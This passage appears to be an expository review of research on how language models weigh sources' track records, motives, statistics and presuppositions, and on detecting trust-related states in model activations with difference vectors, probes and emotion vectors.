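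A sound experiment keeps the claim fixed and changes one property of the source at a time, such as its record, its label (such as "scientist"), its motive, or its independence from other sources. The researcher asks the model each time how probable the claim is. In the example, the answer should be about 0.8 for a user who is right 80 per cent of the time and 0.5 for one who is right half the time. The researcher should also ask, in a separate conversation, which user has the better record. Otherwise, if the model gives the same probability for both users, it is unclear whether it failed to detect the difference or detected it but didn't use it.

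Motive has to be tested separately from track record, because a user with an excellent record may have a reason to lie this time, such as a fine for losing footage. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "motivational vigilance" for attention to such reasons, and reports that models had a basic sensitivity to motives, which was weaker in unfamiliar, realistic settings.

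### Knowing which source is better without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used a similar design in *What Counts as Evidence?*, but recorded choices instead of probabilities. They tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In the main test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four of its last eight. They swapped these records, left everything else the same, and measured how far the model's choices shifted from one answer to the other.

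If we estimate each source's reliability using a flat Beta prior, a source with seven correct answers out of eight gets 0.8 and one with four out of eight gets 0.5. The better source's answer then has a 0.8 probability of being correct. If the two sources' records were swapped, a model that always picks the more probable answer would switch every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. A model that picks answers in proportion to their probability would go from choosing the first source's answer 80 per cent of the time to 20 per cent, an effect of 60 points.

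The table gives results for seven of the models. The last three columns show how many percentage points the choices shifted, regardless of direction.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Records swapped | Reports have separate origins, not a shared one | Order of reports in the text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 6 |
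| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

All seven models could almost always identify which source had the better record, but the effect of that record on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. Qwen3.8-27B could recognize that a source had a poor record but still relied on what it said. GPT-5.4's choices depended little on sources' records but heavily on whether their reports came from separate observations.

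A model's choice between two answers may not reveal a small effect on its confidence. If swapping the records lowered its confidence in an answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the model would still choose that answer. This could matter for Qwen3.5-27B, whose choices depended heavily on the order of the reports, even though the order gave no reason to believe one over the other. Asking for probabilities would show whether the records affected the model's confidence without changing its choices.

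Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models distinguish copied reports from independent ones. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 2 points when a report was repeated, by 6 when another speaker passed it on, and by 59 when the other speaker's report had its own origin. This pattern is what Bayes' rule requires, even though the model almost ignored the sources' records. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points in the same test, although separate origins had made hardly any difference to them in the arrangement shown in the table. A model's sensitivity to independence therefore depends on how the experiment presents the evidence.

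Some models can be prompted to use records more. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping records from 1 to 26 points. Organising the facts by source made no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. The larger model could therefore use the records, but the fact that it weighs them when the prompt tells it to is weak evidence that it would do so when a user simply asks it to delete a folder.

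### Statistics that cannot be right

A source can also gain influence through how it presents a claim. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a work chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retained, and asked each model for its own estimate. In some versions, an analyst in the chat described a plausible method but added statistics that were impossible for that method.

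In one example, the analyst put retention at 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.97 to 49.03. Data on 2,400 customers would give an interval about 4 points wide, not 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously narrow, but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52 to 55 per cent. The other sources averaged about 82 per cent, so that estimate corresponds to a weight of advice between 0.82 and 0.91.

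When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74 per cent as much. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics in isolation but do not use this ability when they combine sources. Their results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that this is true only on some topics. The table shows how often it identified the specific flaw when it reviewed the analyst's claim alone, and the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on its estimates. With equal weighting, the analyst's share would be 25 per cent.

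| Topic | Flaw identified in isolation | Influence without statistics | Influence with valid statistics | Influence with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Return on advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

On disease prevalence, Opus 4.5 nearly always found the flaw in isolation, but the impossible statistics still made the analyst more influential, which suggests that the model didn't fully use its ability to detect the flaw. On advertising, it rarely found the flaw even in isolation, so it had little such ability to use. On customer retention, the impossible statistics added nothing to the analyst's influence, as Pradhan and Goley say should be the case for a rational reader.

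They also gave the models a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. It made the models somewhat more selective but also reduced some justified trust. In Opus 4.5, the weight given to valid statistics fell from 0.68 to 0.50, while the weight given to impossible ones fell further, from 0.67 to 0.28. They report that the checklist caused blanket scepticism, but the gap between the two weights widened in all six models. Using such a checklist in practice would require already knowing what was wrong.

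### How far a good record extends

A user who is careful with files may be careless with budgets, so a track record should count for more on some questions than on others. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how far six models extend a source's track record to new questions. The prompt described a village where two informants had each made 20 weekly forecasts of the river level. One had been right 18 times and the other 10.

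If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a model should assign a new forecast a probability of about 90 per cent if it comes from the better informant and 50 per cent if it comes from the other, a difference of 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close to this, with differences of 41 and 38 points. GPT-5's difference was 19 points and Llama 3.3 70B's was 16, so they used the record but gave it less weight.

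Guan then had the informants explain events in the village. One might blame a recurring fever on conditions in the goat pens or on spirits of the burial ground, for example. Five of the models scored natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them, but the difference for spiritual explanations was at most 6 points. The informants' forecasting records hardly affected Llama's scores for either kind of explanation.

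The models may have treated the forecaster's record on rivers as irrelevant to spirits. Or they may have given spiritual claims such low starting probabilities that no endorsement could raise them much. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave these claims a probability of 3.7 per cent when nobody endorsed them. If it had treated the forecaster as right 90 per cent of the time about spirits too, Bayes' rule would have raised this to about 26 per cent, but the record made a difference of only 0.3 percentage points. A low starting point therefore can't explain Haiku's result. It may explain Qwen's, because Qwen started at zero, and a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. When Guan asked the models to answer as residents of a village that believes in spirits, Qwen started at 26 per cent and applied the record about equally to spiritual and natural claims, while Haiku still applied it mainly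 to natural claims.

These results are weaker evidence that the models can limit trust to a task than the contrast between natural and spiritual matters suggests. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 distinguished natural matters from spiritual ones much better than they distinguished one practical skill from another. They gave the record of river forecasts as much weight for natural causes in general as for new river forecasts, even though skill at predicting a river is little evidence of skill at explaining fevers.

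The informants' accounts of their method also mattered. When the better forecaster claimed to hear from a river spirit instead of reading a marked post in the water, all six models gave the forecaster's record less weight on questions about natural causes. In Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the informants fell from 23 to 8 points, although the record was the same. Haiku and Qwen reacted just as strongly to a forecaster who relied on intuition, so they may have been responding to the lack of a method that anyone could check.

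### Learning something and hearing that someone said it

Most claims come with less information about their source than the claims in Guan's village. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested how models treat a claim when the prompt reveals only that it has a source. Each model was given a short description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In separate requests, the prompt also included a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that".

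Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and a way of running it. When the sentence was something the model had learned, all of them changed their estimates in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. Attributing the sentence to an unnamed person reduced the change by 2 to 9 points in 13 configurations and had no clear effect in the other two. The estimates of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol moved by 25 points for learned information and 20 for reported information, so an anonymous report had about four-fifths as much effect. This can't show whether the model was too trusting, because nobody knows how reliable "someone" is, and Jhang makes no claim about the right amount of trust.

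In OLMo-2-7B, the discount for unnamed sources applied only to reports that supported the statement. Those reports lost two-thirds of their effect on the probability the model gave the statement, while reports against it lost none.

Reports also caused more changes in the wrong direction, whose share rose from 16 to 22 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. Jhang concludes that attributing a sentence to someone does more than weaken its effect. But a model's answers vary somewhat between requests, and the smaller the true change, the more often this variation will make it appear to go in the wrong direction. Repeating each question many times and averaging the answers would show whether the reversals are real.

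### Going along with a user's assumption

A user can also introduce a claim without stating it. A user who writes "Now that the backup is done, delete the originals" presents the backup as settled and asks only for the deletion. Linguists call this kind of claim a presupposition. *CREPE* (2022), which presents a benchmark of questions written by people looking for information, defines a presupposition as a condition a speaker would normally expect to be common ground. A listener who had not heard about the backup can accommodate the speaker by treating it as common ground so that the conversation can continue.

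Language models often accept presuppositions that are false. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines whether how readily models adopt a presupposition depends on the wording that introduces it, the sentence around it, and the probability of the scenario. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports that in two studies with German prompts on politically sensitive subjects, models frequently accepted false presuppositions when given no explicit instructions about them.

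Accommodation can look like trust because in both cases the assistant may delete a folder at the user's request without asking for proof. But trust should depend on the user's competence, honesty and record, while accommodation depends on how she phrases the request and on the assistant's willingness to keep the conversation moving. Similarly, a person may let a false remark pass at dinner without believing it or trusting the speaker.

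Sperber and colleagues argue that to understand an utterance, a hearer must adopt a tentative "stance of trust" and interpret it as if they were going to accept it. The hearer stays vigilant and accepts the utterance only if they find no reason to doubt it. On this view, a model that goes along with a false assumption in a request may have interpreted the request correctly without assessing the assumption.

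Other psychologists think people accept a statement before they assess it. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told people the supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then signalled whether each statement was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests they had believed them at first. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing followed from these statements being false, so people had no reason to be vigilant. Hasson and colleagues later used statements that would have consequences if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and automatic acceptance disappeared.

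A researcher could separate accommodation from trust in the backup case by varying the wording and the user's record independently. Users with good and bad records would say "I have made a backup" in half the runs and mention the backup in passing in the other half. If the assistant deletes the folder whenever the user mentions the backup in passing, whatever her record, it is accommodating her. The researcher could also ask the assistant in a separate conversation how likely it is that the backup exists. If it answers 30 per cent and deletes the originals anyway, it is not acting on trust in what the user said.

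### When labels and popularity displace the record

Models used a source's track record best when the prompt gave it as numbers and the new question resembled the earlier ones. In ordinary use, a model often gets only a name or job title and has to infer how reliable the source is.

Guan tested whether a speaker's job title affects how credible language models find two obscure, meaningless statements in New Age language. In an earlier study of 10,195 people in 24 countries, participants found such statements more credible from a scientist (4.34 on a seven-point scale) than from a spiritual guru (3.69). The models mostly found the spiritual leader more credible, whether they answered as themselves or in the role of an original participant. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most models found the scientist more credible, mainly because the spiritual leader lost credibility.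 All the statements were equally meaningless, so the models seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the vocabulary. Two statements of each kind are too few to show how general this is.

Jhang cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media as sources, but reversed this preference when a claim from a less credible source was repeated several times. If the repetitions are copies of one report, together they should count no more than the original.

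Another test used real news outlets. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of 132 outlets had given a particular answer and asked again. The claimed answers ranged from a third of the true figure to three times it. The outlets varied in popularity and, separately, in their published reliability ratings.

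The models barely distinguished reliable outlets from unreliable ones. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability on how far they changed their answers, though both effects were small. They also changed their answers about as much for claims that took them further from the truth as for claims that brought them closer. Newer and larger models were better at judging claims, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

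The questions may make the models look worse than they are. One was about Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. Any outlet that reported such a figure would probably have copied it from official statistics, so the outlet's general reliability may have little bearing on whether the figure is correct. An unreliable outlet's account of a disputed political event would be a fairer test.

The models' insensitivity to reliability could mean that they lack information about which outlets are reliable, or that they have it but don't use it, as some of the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did with records. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source's reliability before it answered again, improved some aspects of its judgement. This suggests that the problem is at least partly a failure to use information the model already has.

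## Finding trust in a model's activations

Some language models can identify which of two sources has the better record but ignore that record when choosing which source to rely on. Researchers who see only a model's answers have to ask the right question to discover this. Others look for information about the sources' records in the model's activations. They use either the difference between average activations or a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations.

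### Subtracting averages and comparing vectors

Suppose a network had only two activations per token. A researcher runs it on stories in which one colleague trusts another and averages the activations, which gives (5, 2). For stories about distrust, the average is (1, 5). Subtracting the distrust average from the trust average gives a trust vector of (4, −3). On average, the first activation is higher in the trust stories and the second is lower.

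To get a reading for a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching entry in the vector, adds the results, and divides by the vector's length, √(4² + 3²) = 5. In the backup case, if the user's message produces activations of (6, 1), its reading is (24 − 3) / 5 = 4.2. A message with activations of (2, 4) has a reading of (8 − 12) / 5 = −0.8. The midpoint of the two averages has a reading of 0.3, so the first message is more like the trust stories and the second is more like the distrust stories.

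Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which depends on their directions but not their lengths:

cosine similarity of **a** and **b** = (**a** · **b**) / (length of **a** × length of **b**)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the vector for competence were (3, −4), its cosine similarity with trust would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

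In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. But vectors derived from similar stories about the same two people are far from random, so researchers need to know which cosines are normal for such vectors.

### Trust and related concepts in GPT-J-6B

Debnath and colleagues used this method to test which human theory of trust best matches the trust vector in GPT-J-6B. For each concept, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in each one-line story, calculated the difference between the two sets of 100 stories at each of the 28 layers, and averaged those differences to get one vector.

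To set a threshold for strong similarity, they first made vectors for 30 emotions and attitudes, 15 positive, such as happiness and patience, and 15 negative, such as anger and greed. Each had two vectors, one for each direction between Katherine and Alice, which made 60 vectors and 1,770 pairs. About a fifth of the pairs had a cosine above 0.6, so they used 0.6 as the threshold.

They then compared Katherine's trust in Alice with 20 concepts from five theories. The table shows 11 of them.

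| Concept | Cosine similarity with trust |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.92 |
| Cooperation | 0.90 |
| Willingness | 0.89 |
| Competence | 0.85 |
| Reliability | 0.77 |
| Honesty | 0.74 |
| Integrity | 0.56 |
| Expectation | 0.22 |
| Dependency | 0.18 |
| Benevolence | −0.14 |
| Risk | −0.85 |

They scored each theory by the average similarity of its concepts to trust and by how many of its concepts exceeded the threshold. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory came first on both measures. The last column below shows the averages recalculated without benevolence and risk, the only two concepts with negative scores.

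| Theory | Average similarity | Concepts above 0.6 | Average without benevolence and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.73 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 | 0.70 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 | 0.67 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Mayer and colleagues | 0.45 | 5 of 9 | 0.72 |

The ranking depends heavily on which concepts are included and how they are counted. McKnight's theory, which is about trust between people who have just begun to work together, moves from fourth place to first if we leave out benevolence. Mayer and colleagues' theory is last only because it includes both benevolence and risk. Counting the concepts above the threshold also favours theories with more concepts. If we use the share of each theory's concepts above the threshold instead, McKnight's theory ranks first, with 83 per cent.

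The threshold is also easier to reach than "the top fifth" suggests. About half of the 1,770 pairs combine a positive concept with a negative one, and most of those probably have low or negative cosines. If every pair above 0.6 comes from the other half, where both concepts are positive or both are negative, about 41 per cent of the pairs in that half exceed the threshold. A positive concept could therefore pass it without any special connection to trust.

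### Whether general positivity explains the pattern

The concepts closest to trust are mostly qualities people like in a colleague. Expectation and dependency, which are neither good nor bad in themselves, score low, even though most definitions of trust include expectation. This pattern would make sense if the vector mainly tracked whether a story was positive.

But positivity can't explain the two negative scores. The stories for benevolence showed Alice kindly helping Katherine, and their opposites showed Alice spitefully harming her. The stories for risk showed Katherine willing to take a risk to help Alice, and their opposites showed her unwilling. In both cases the stories are clearly friendlier than their opposites, so a vector for positivity should give both concepts high scores.

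Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J-6B doesn't connect these concepts with trust the way the theories do. The stories may explain the result for risk. If Katherine risks her own deadline to help Alice, she is being generous, but she isn't relying on anything Alice will do. Mayer and colleagues meant the risk of relying on what someone else will do.

Benevolence is harder to explain, because its stories are very similar to those for willingness, in which Alice is willing to help Katherine with her work, yet willingness scores 0.89 and benevolence −0.14. The model's concepts of willing help and kind help seem unlikely to differ so much. The vectors may instead reflect something incidental, such as the length of the stories. In many language models, the first token has much larger activations than the others, so it affects the average more in a short story than in a long one. If the stories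 about trust were longer than those about distrust, but the stories about kindness were shorter than those about spite, this alone could make the trust and benevolence vectors less similar.

A researcher could test both explanations. For length, the obvious control is to rewrite the stories so that both sets have the same number of tokens. For positivity, the researcher could write cheerful and gloomy stories about Katherine and Alice that have nothing to do with trust, such as a pleasant lunch and a rained-off picnic, and derive a positivity vector from them. The next step is to remove the part of each concept's vector that lies along the positivity vector and compare what is left. If *c* is the original cosine between trust and competence, and *p* and *q* are their cosines with positivity, the new cosine is

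(*c* − *pq*) / √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²))

The cosine between trust and competence is 0.85 before positivity is removed from both vectors. If each vector has a cosine of 0.9 with positivity, removing it lowers the value to 0.04 / 0.19, or about 0.2, so positivity accounted for most of the similarity. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with positivity, the value only falls to 0.8, and most of the similarity comes from something else. Happiness and friendliness were already among the 30 concepts, so their cosines with trust would give a first indication of positivity's contribution without any new stories.

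Good materials for this control would separate being trustworthy from being friendly. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) provides sentences rated on how they portray a particular person or group. It follows recent psychology in dividing warmth into trust, which covers honesty and morality, and sociability. Sentences rated high on one and low on the other could show which of the two a vector responds to.

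### Training a probe

A probe starts from examples with labels, such as activations for 1,000 messages that people have marked as trustworthy or untrustworthy. The usual kind, logistic regression, gives each activation a weight. It multiplies the activations by their weights, adds them up with a constant, and converts the total *t* into a probability:

probability that the message is trustworthy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

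A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a total of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on messages left out of training, because a probe with thousands of weights could match the training labels by fitting quirks of those particular examples.

A probe's weights form a direction, as the difference between averages does, but the two directions often differ. Suppose trustworthy messages raise one activation by 2 on average and a second by 1. The difference between averages is then (2, 1), which points mostly along the first activation. But if the first activation varies widely for other reasons and the second hardly does, a probe would put more weight on the second, because it more reliably indicates whether a message is trustworthy.

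This improves probes' predictions but also makes it easier for them to learn shortcuts. If trustworthy messages in the training set tend to be longer, a probe may learn to detect length. It may also read information that the model never uses. *TrustMI* (2026) addresses this last problem by learning a direction that changes a model's trust decisions.

### Probing for trustworthy reviews

In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their texts were 1,400 personal accounts of purchases. *Beyond Text* (2024), which uses the same dataset, describes them as reviews of expensive products or services. Readers had rated how trustworthy each review seemed from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as high and the rest as low.

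The trustee in this study is the writer of a review, so the study concerns perceived trustworthiness. Unlike the stories about Katherine and Alice, the reviews didn't have to be about one person trusting another.

The researchers took activations from the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama and Mistral each have 1,024 heads and Qwen has 784. The researchers used a separate probe for each head, based on that head's activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the best head in each model.

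| Model | Layer of the best head | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 66.5% | 66.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 61.8% | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 66.9% | 67.4 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that the models encode perceived trustworthiness without explicit supervision. They had not trained these models on the readers' ratings, but in the prompt they told the model that it was an evaluator of trustworthiness, showed it the review, and asked it to answer "high" or "low". At the last token, the model was about to answer, so the probe may have detected the answer they had asked for. Using the same reviews with a different question, such as what product the writer bought, would show whether the model also encodes trustworthiness when nobody asks about it.

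### Picking the best of a thousand probes

An accuracy of 61.8 per cent sounds clearly better than guessing, but it is the highest of hundreds of scores. The researchers used 80 per cent of the reviews for training and 20 per cent, about 280, for testing. A probe that has learned nothing gets about half of them right, but its score varies by chance. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

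√(0.5 × 0.5 / 280) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. A single useless probe would rarely score above 56 per cent. However, the highest of 1,000 independent scores is typically about 3.2 standard errors above the average, so the best of 1,000 useless probes would be right about 60 per cent of the time.

The classes are also slightly unequal. The models' scores for each class, compared with their weighted averages, imply that about 55 per cent of the reviews counted as high. A probe that always answered "high" would therefore be right about 55 per cent of the time, and the best of a set of useless probes that lean towards "high" could score about 61 per cent, just below Qwen's 61.8 per cent.

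In practice, the heads' errors overlap because the heads process the same reviews and pass information to one another. This leaves fewer independent chances of a lucky score, which makes Qwen's result somewhat more convincing. If the 1,000 heads were equivalent to 100 independent ones, the best useless probe would reach about 57 or 58 per cent.

The results for Llama and Mistral are more than five standard errors above 50 per cent, so luck alone can't explain them. But picking the best-scoring head could still have inflated them. If 100 independent heads each classified 60 per cent of reviews correctly in the long run, the best of them would score about 67 per cent on a test of this size.

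To avoid this, a researcher can choose the best head using one set of reviews and measure its accuracy on another. Yeo and colleagues mention only training and test sets, so they may have picked the best heads by their test scores. Another method, which also accounts for overlap between heads, is to shuffle the labels, retrain all the probes, and record the best score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the best score can get by chance.

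Their other results give mixed evidence for a real signal. Probes on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, were at least as accurate as those on the heads and did best in the middle to late layers. But the best linear probes came from layers 24, 25 and 32 in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, while the best nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, came from layers 16, 2 and 10. Either the information is spread widely through the network, or which layer scores highest is largely a matter of chance.

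The low accuracy may be due to the ratings rather than the models, because readers disagree about which reviews are trustworthy. Training the models themselves on the ratings raised accuracy only from 56–65 per cent to 63–67 per cent, so the ratings may be too inconsistent for any probe to do much better.

The F1 scores are less informative than the accuracies. F1 combines the share of reviews labeled "high" that are actually high with the share of high reviews that the probe finds. A probe that labels every review "high" gets 0.55 on the first and 1 on the second, for an F1 of 2 × 0.55 × 1 / 1.55 = 0.71. If the reported scores refer to the "high" class, as Qwen's unusually high figure suggests, all three best probes scored below 0.71.

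Yeo and colleagues also trained probes to predict how the reviewers had felt and what they had thought about their experience. F1 scores were highest for joy, fairness, certainty, the purchase's relevance to the writer's goals and the writer's responsibility for what happened. They were lower for disgust and difficulty. The researchers argue that the models best encode the qualities most closely tied to trust. But always answering "high" gives an F1 of 0.89 for a quality that 80 per cent of writers report, and 0.33 for one that 20 per cent report. Few people are disgusted by an expensive purchase, so some of the ranking may reflect how common each answer was. Comparing each score with that of a constant answer would show whether it does.

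A map of the differences between high- and low-trust reviews has a similar weakness. The researchers compared the average size of each head's activations for the two groups, then divided each difference by the largest one in the model. The largest value is therefore always 1 or −1, even if the labels are random, so the pattern means little without a comparison map made from shuffled labels.

### How Anthropic tested its emotion vectors

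Sofroniew and colleagues used more controls in their study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the vector for "afraid" couldn't simply detect the word "afraid". They averaged activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.

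They then subtracted the average for all the emotions, rather than the average for an opposite emotion. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being fiction about people with strong feelings. To remove other irrelevant features, they ran the model on neutral dialogues and found the directions in which its activations varied most, keeping enough of them to explain half the variance. Then they removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions. Their main findings also held without this step.

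Neutral text wouldn't control for positivity in a trust vector, because neutral dialogues don't vary much in how positive they are. The emotion vectors still differed mainly in pleasantness, and the direction most closely related to pleasantness accounted for 26 per cent of their variance. A trust vector made the same way would need a separate control for positivity.

The validation tests are the part most worth copying. In one, the researchers wrote messages that implied an emotion without naming it. For example, a message from a user whose daughter had just taken her first steps should activate the "happy" vector. The vectors generally responded to the intended scenarios. Because the messages were requests for advice, a probe that had only learned the style of the training stories would probably have failed.

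Another test kept the wording almost the same and changed a number. A user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams or a life-threatening 8,000. The vector for "terrified" showed no clear difference in the early layers, but in later layers it was more active for the higher dose. Because tone and length were the same, the vector must have responded to what the dose meant.

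To run this test on the backup case, the researcher could have the user write "*n* of my last ten backups were empty", with *n* ranging from 0 to 9. The reading along a vector for trust in the user should fall as *n* rises. For comparison, the user could write that it rained on *n* of the last ten days of filming. If the reading falls by the same amount, the vector is probably responding to bad news. The researcher could also vary how many backups another technician had got wrong, which should leave trust in this user roughly unchanged.

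### Suspicion is on the list, but trust is not

The 171 emotion words in Anthropic's study don't include "trust" or "trusting", so the study has no trust vector. They do include "suspicious", "skeptical", "paranoid" and "vigilant". Other researchers have counted trust as an emotion. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) uses a collection of 6,600 descriptions of events. The writers chose what they had felt from a list of 12 emotions, including trust, or chose "no emotion". Human-written descriptions like these could be used to build a trust vector and compare it with the vectors for joy and relief.

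Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their vectors into ten clusters. "Suspicious", "paranoid" and "vigilant" formed their own cluster, separate from anger and from fear, which suggests that the model's concept of suspicion is more than general negativity. "Skeptical" was grouped with anger, and "safe" with peaceful contentment.

A low reading on the suspicion vector may not indicate trust. The reading would also be low in an assistant that hasn't considered whether the backup exists, or in one that has just met the user and knows nothing about them. Researchers could treat the vector as a measure of both trust and distrust only if they regard the two as opposite ends of one scale, and they would still need to check that the reading keeps falling as evidence in the user's favour builds up.

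The list also includes "vulnerable", in a cluster that Claude named "Despair and Shame". Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which a person can have while feeling comfortable. The "vulnerable" vector comes from stories about characters who feel vulnerable, so it is unlikely to detect that willingness.

These vectors can also be active without concerning another party. In transcripts from Claude's training, the "paranoid" vector was active while the Assistant repeatedly checked its own answers. The Assistant had no reason to suspect anyone, so a monitor that classified this as distrust of the user would have been wrong.

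In another of Anthropic's examples, which is closer to the backup case, a user asked the Assistant to review a contract they said they had attached, but the file was missing. The "surprised" vector was hardly active during the user's message, and then its activation rose sharply when the Assistant noticed the missing file. The model had detected that the user's claim was false, but it may not have come to trust the user less, since many people who forget an attachment are otherwise reliable.

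### Trust in a particular person

Since emotion vectors don't persistently track any one party's state, a trust vector might not either. But trust should persist when the subject changes. If an assistant distrusts Bob because his last two backups were empty, it should still distrust him after ten messages about lunch.

The model can, however, retrieve an emotion when it becomes relevant again. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people felt different emotions and a later sentence mentioned both again. When the text returned to one person, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other's stayed low. The model had linked each emotion to the right person, even though neither vector was active the whole time.

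Trust might work the same way. The activation of a distrust vector could rise when the assistant reads about Bob's empty backups, fall during the messages about lunch, and rise again when Bob asks it to delete a folder. A researcher who measured it only during the messages about lunch would wrongly conclude that the assistant had forgotten about the backups.

The researchers also tried to find a state that persists throughout a dialogue. They generated dialogues in which a character's emotion was plain, hidden or irrelevant to the conversation, and trained a probe to identify it from 15 possibilities. On dialogues not used in training, the probe was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect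 that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

Probes of trust could have the same problem, which testing on held-out data from the same dataset did not expose. A trust probe that works on unseen product reviews might fail on requests to delete files. The emotion probe's failure doesn't prove that the model has no lasting record of each character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that such a record could be nonlinear, or stored with the earlier tokens.

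It can also be unclear whose state a vector represents. In dialogues, the researchers found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or the Assistant, since the same vectors appeared in dialogues between two people with generic names.

If trust follows this pattern, a vector for the current speaker's trust could be active when the user writes "I know you'll be careful with these files" and again when the assistant accepts the user's claim about a backup. The first case involves the user's trust in the assistant, and the second involves the assistant's trust in the user. Similarly, in the stories about Katherine and Alice, if the vector for Katherine's trust in Alice were almost identical to the one for Alice's trust in Katherine, either vector would indicate only that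 one of them trusts the other.

The choice of which token to read from therefore matters. In Anthropic's study, readings at the token just before the Assistant's reply predicted the reply's emotional content with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The token before the reply is thus the natural place to look for the Assistant's trust in a user.

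The target test, with two users in one conversation, could use readings at that token. Alice's backups have always been sound, while some of Bob's have failed. After some unrelated messages, each asks the assistant in identical words to delete a folder. If the reading is lower for Bob, and becomes lower for Alice when the researcher swaps their records, the vector distinguishes between them. If it is equally low for both, Bob's failures have made the assistant wary in general.

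## Testing whether the representation drives behaviour

If a reading of trust is lower for Bob, whose backups have failed, than for Alice, the model represents the two differently. It may still delete a folder for either of them without checking. Only the control test can show whether the difference affects the model's behaviour.

### Why a readable property may go unused

A probe can read information that the model never uses, because language models carry forward a lot that might help predict a later word. An assistant could keep track of Bob's empty backups only in case someone asks about them.

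Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap for a probe that reads whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked if factual statements were true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked its 16,384 features once by how well each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings shared only 12 members.

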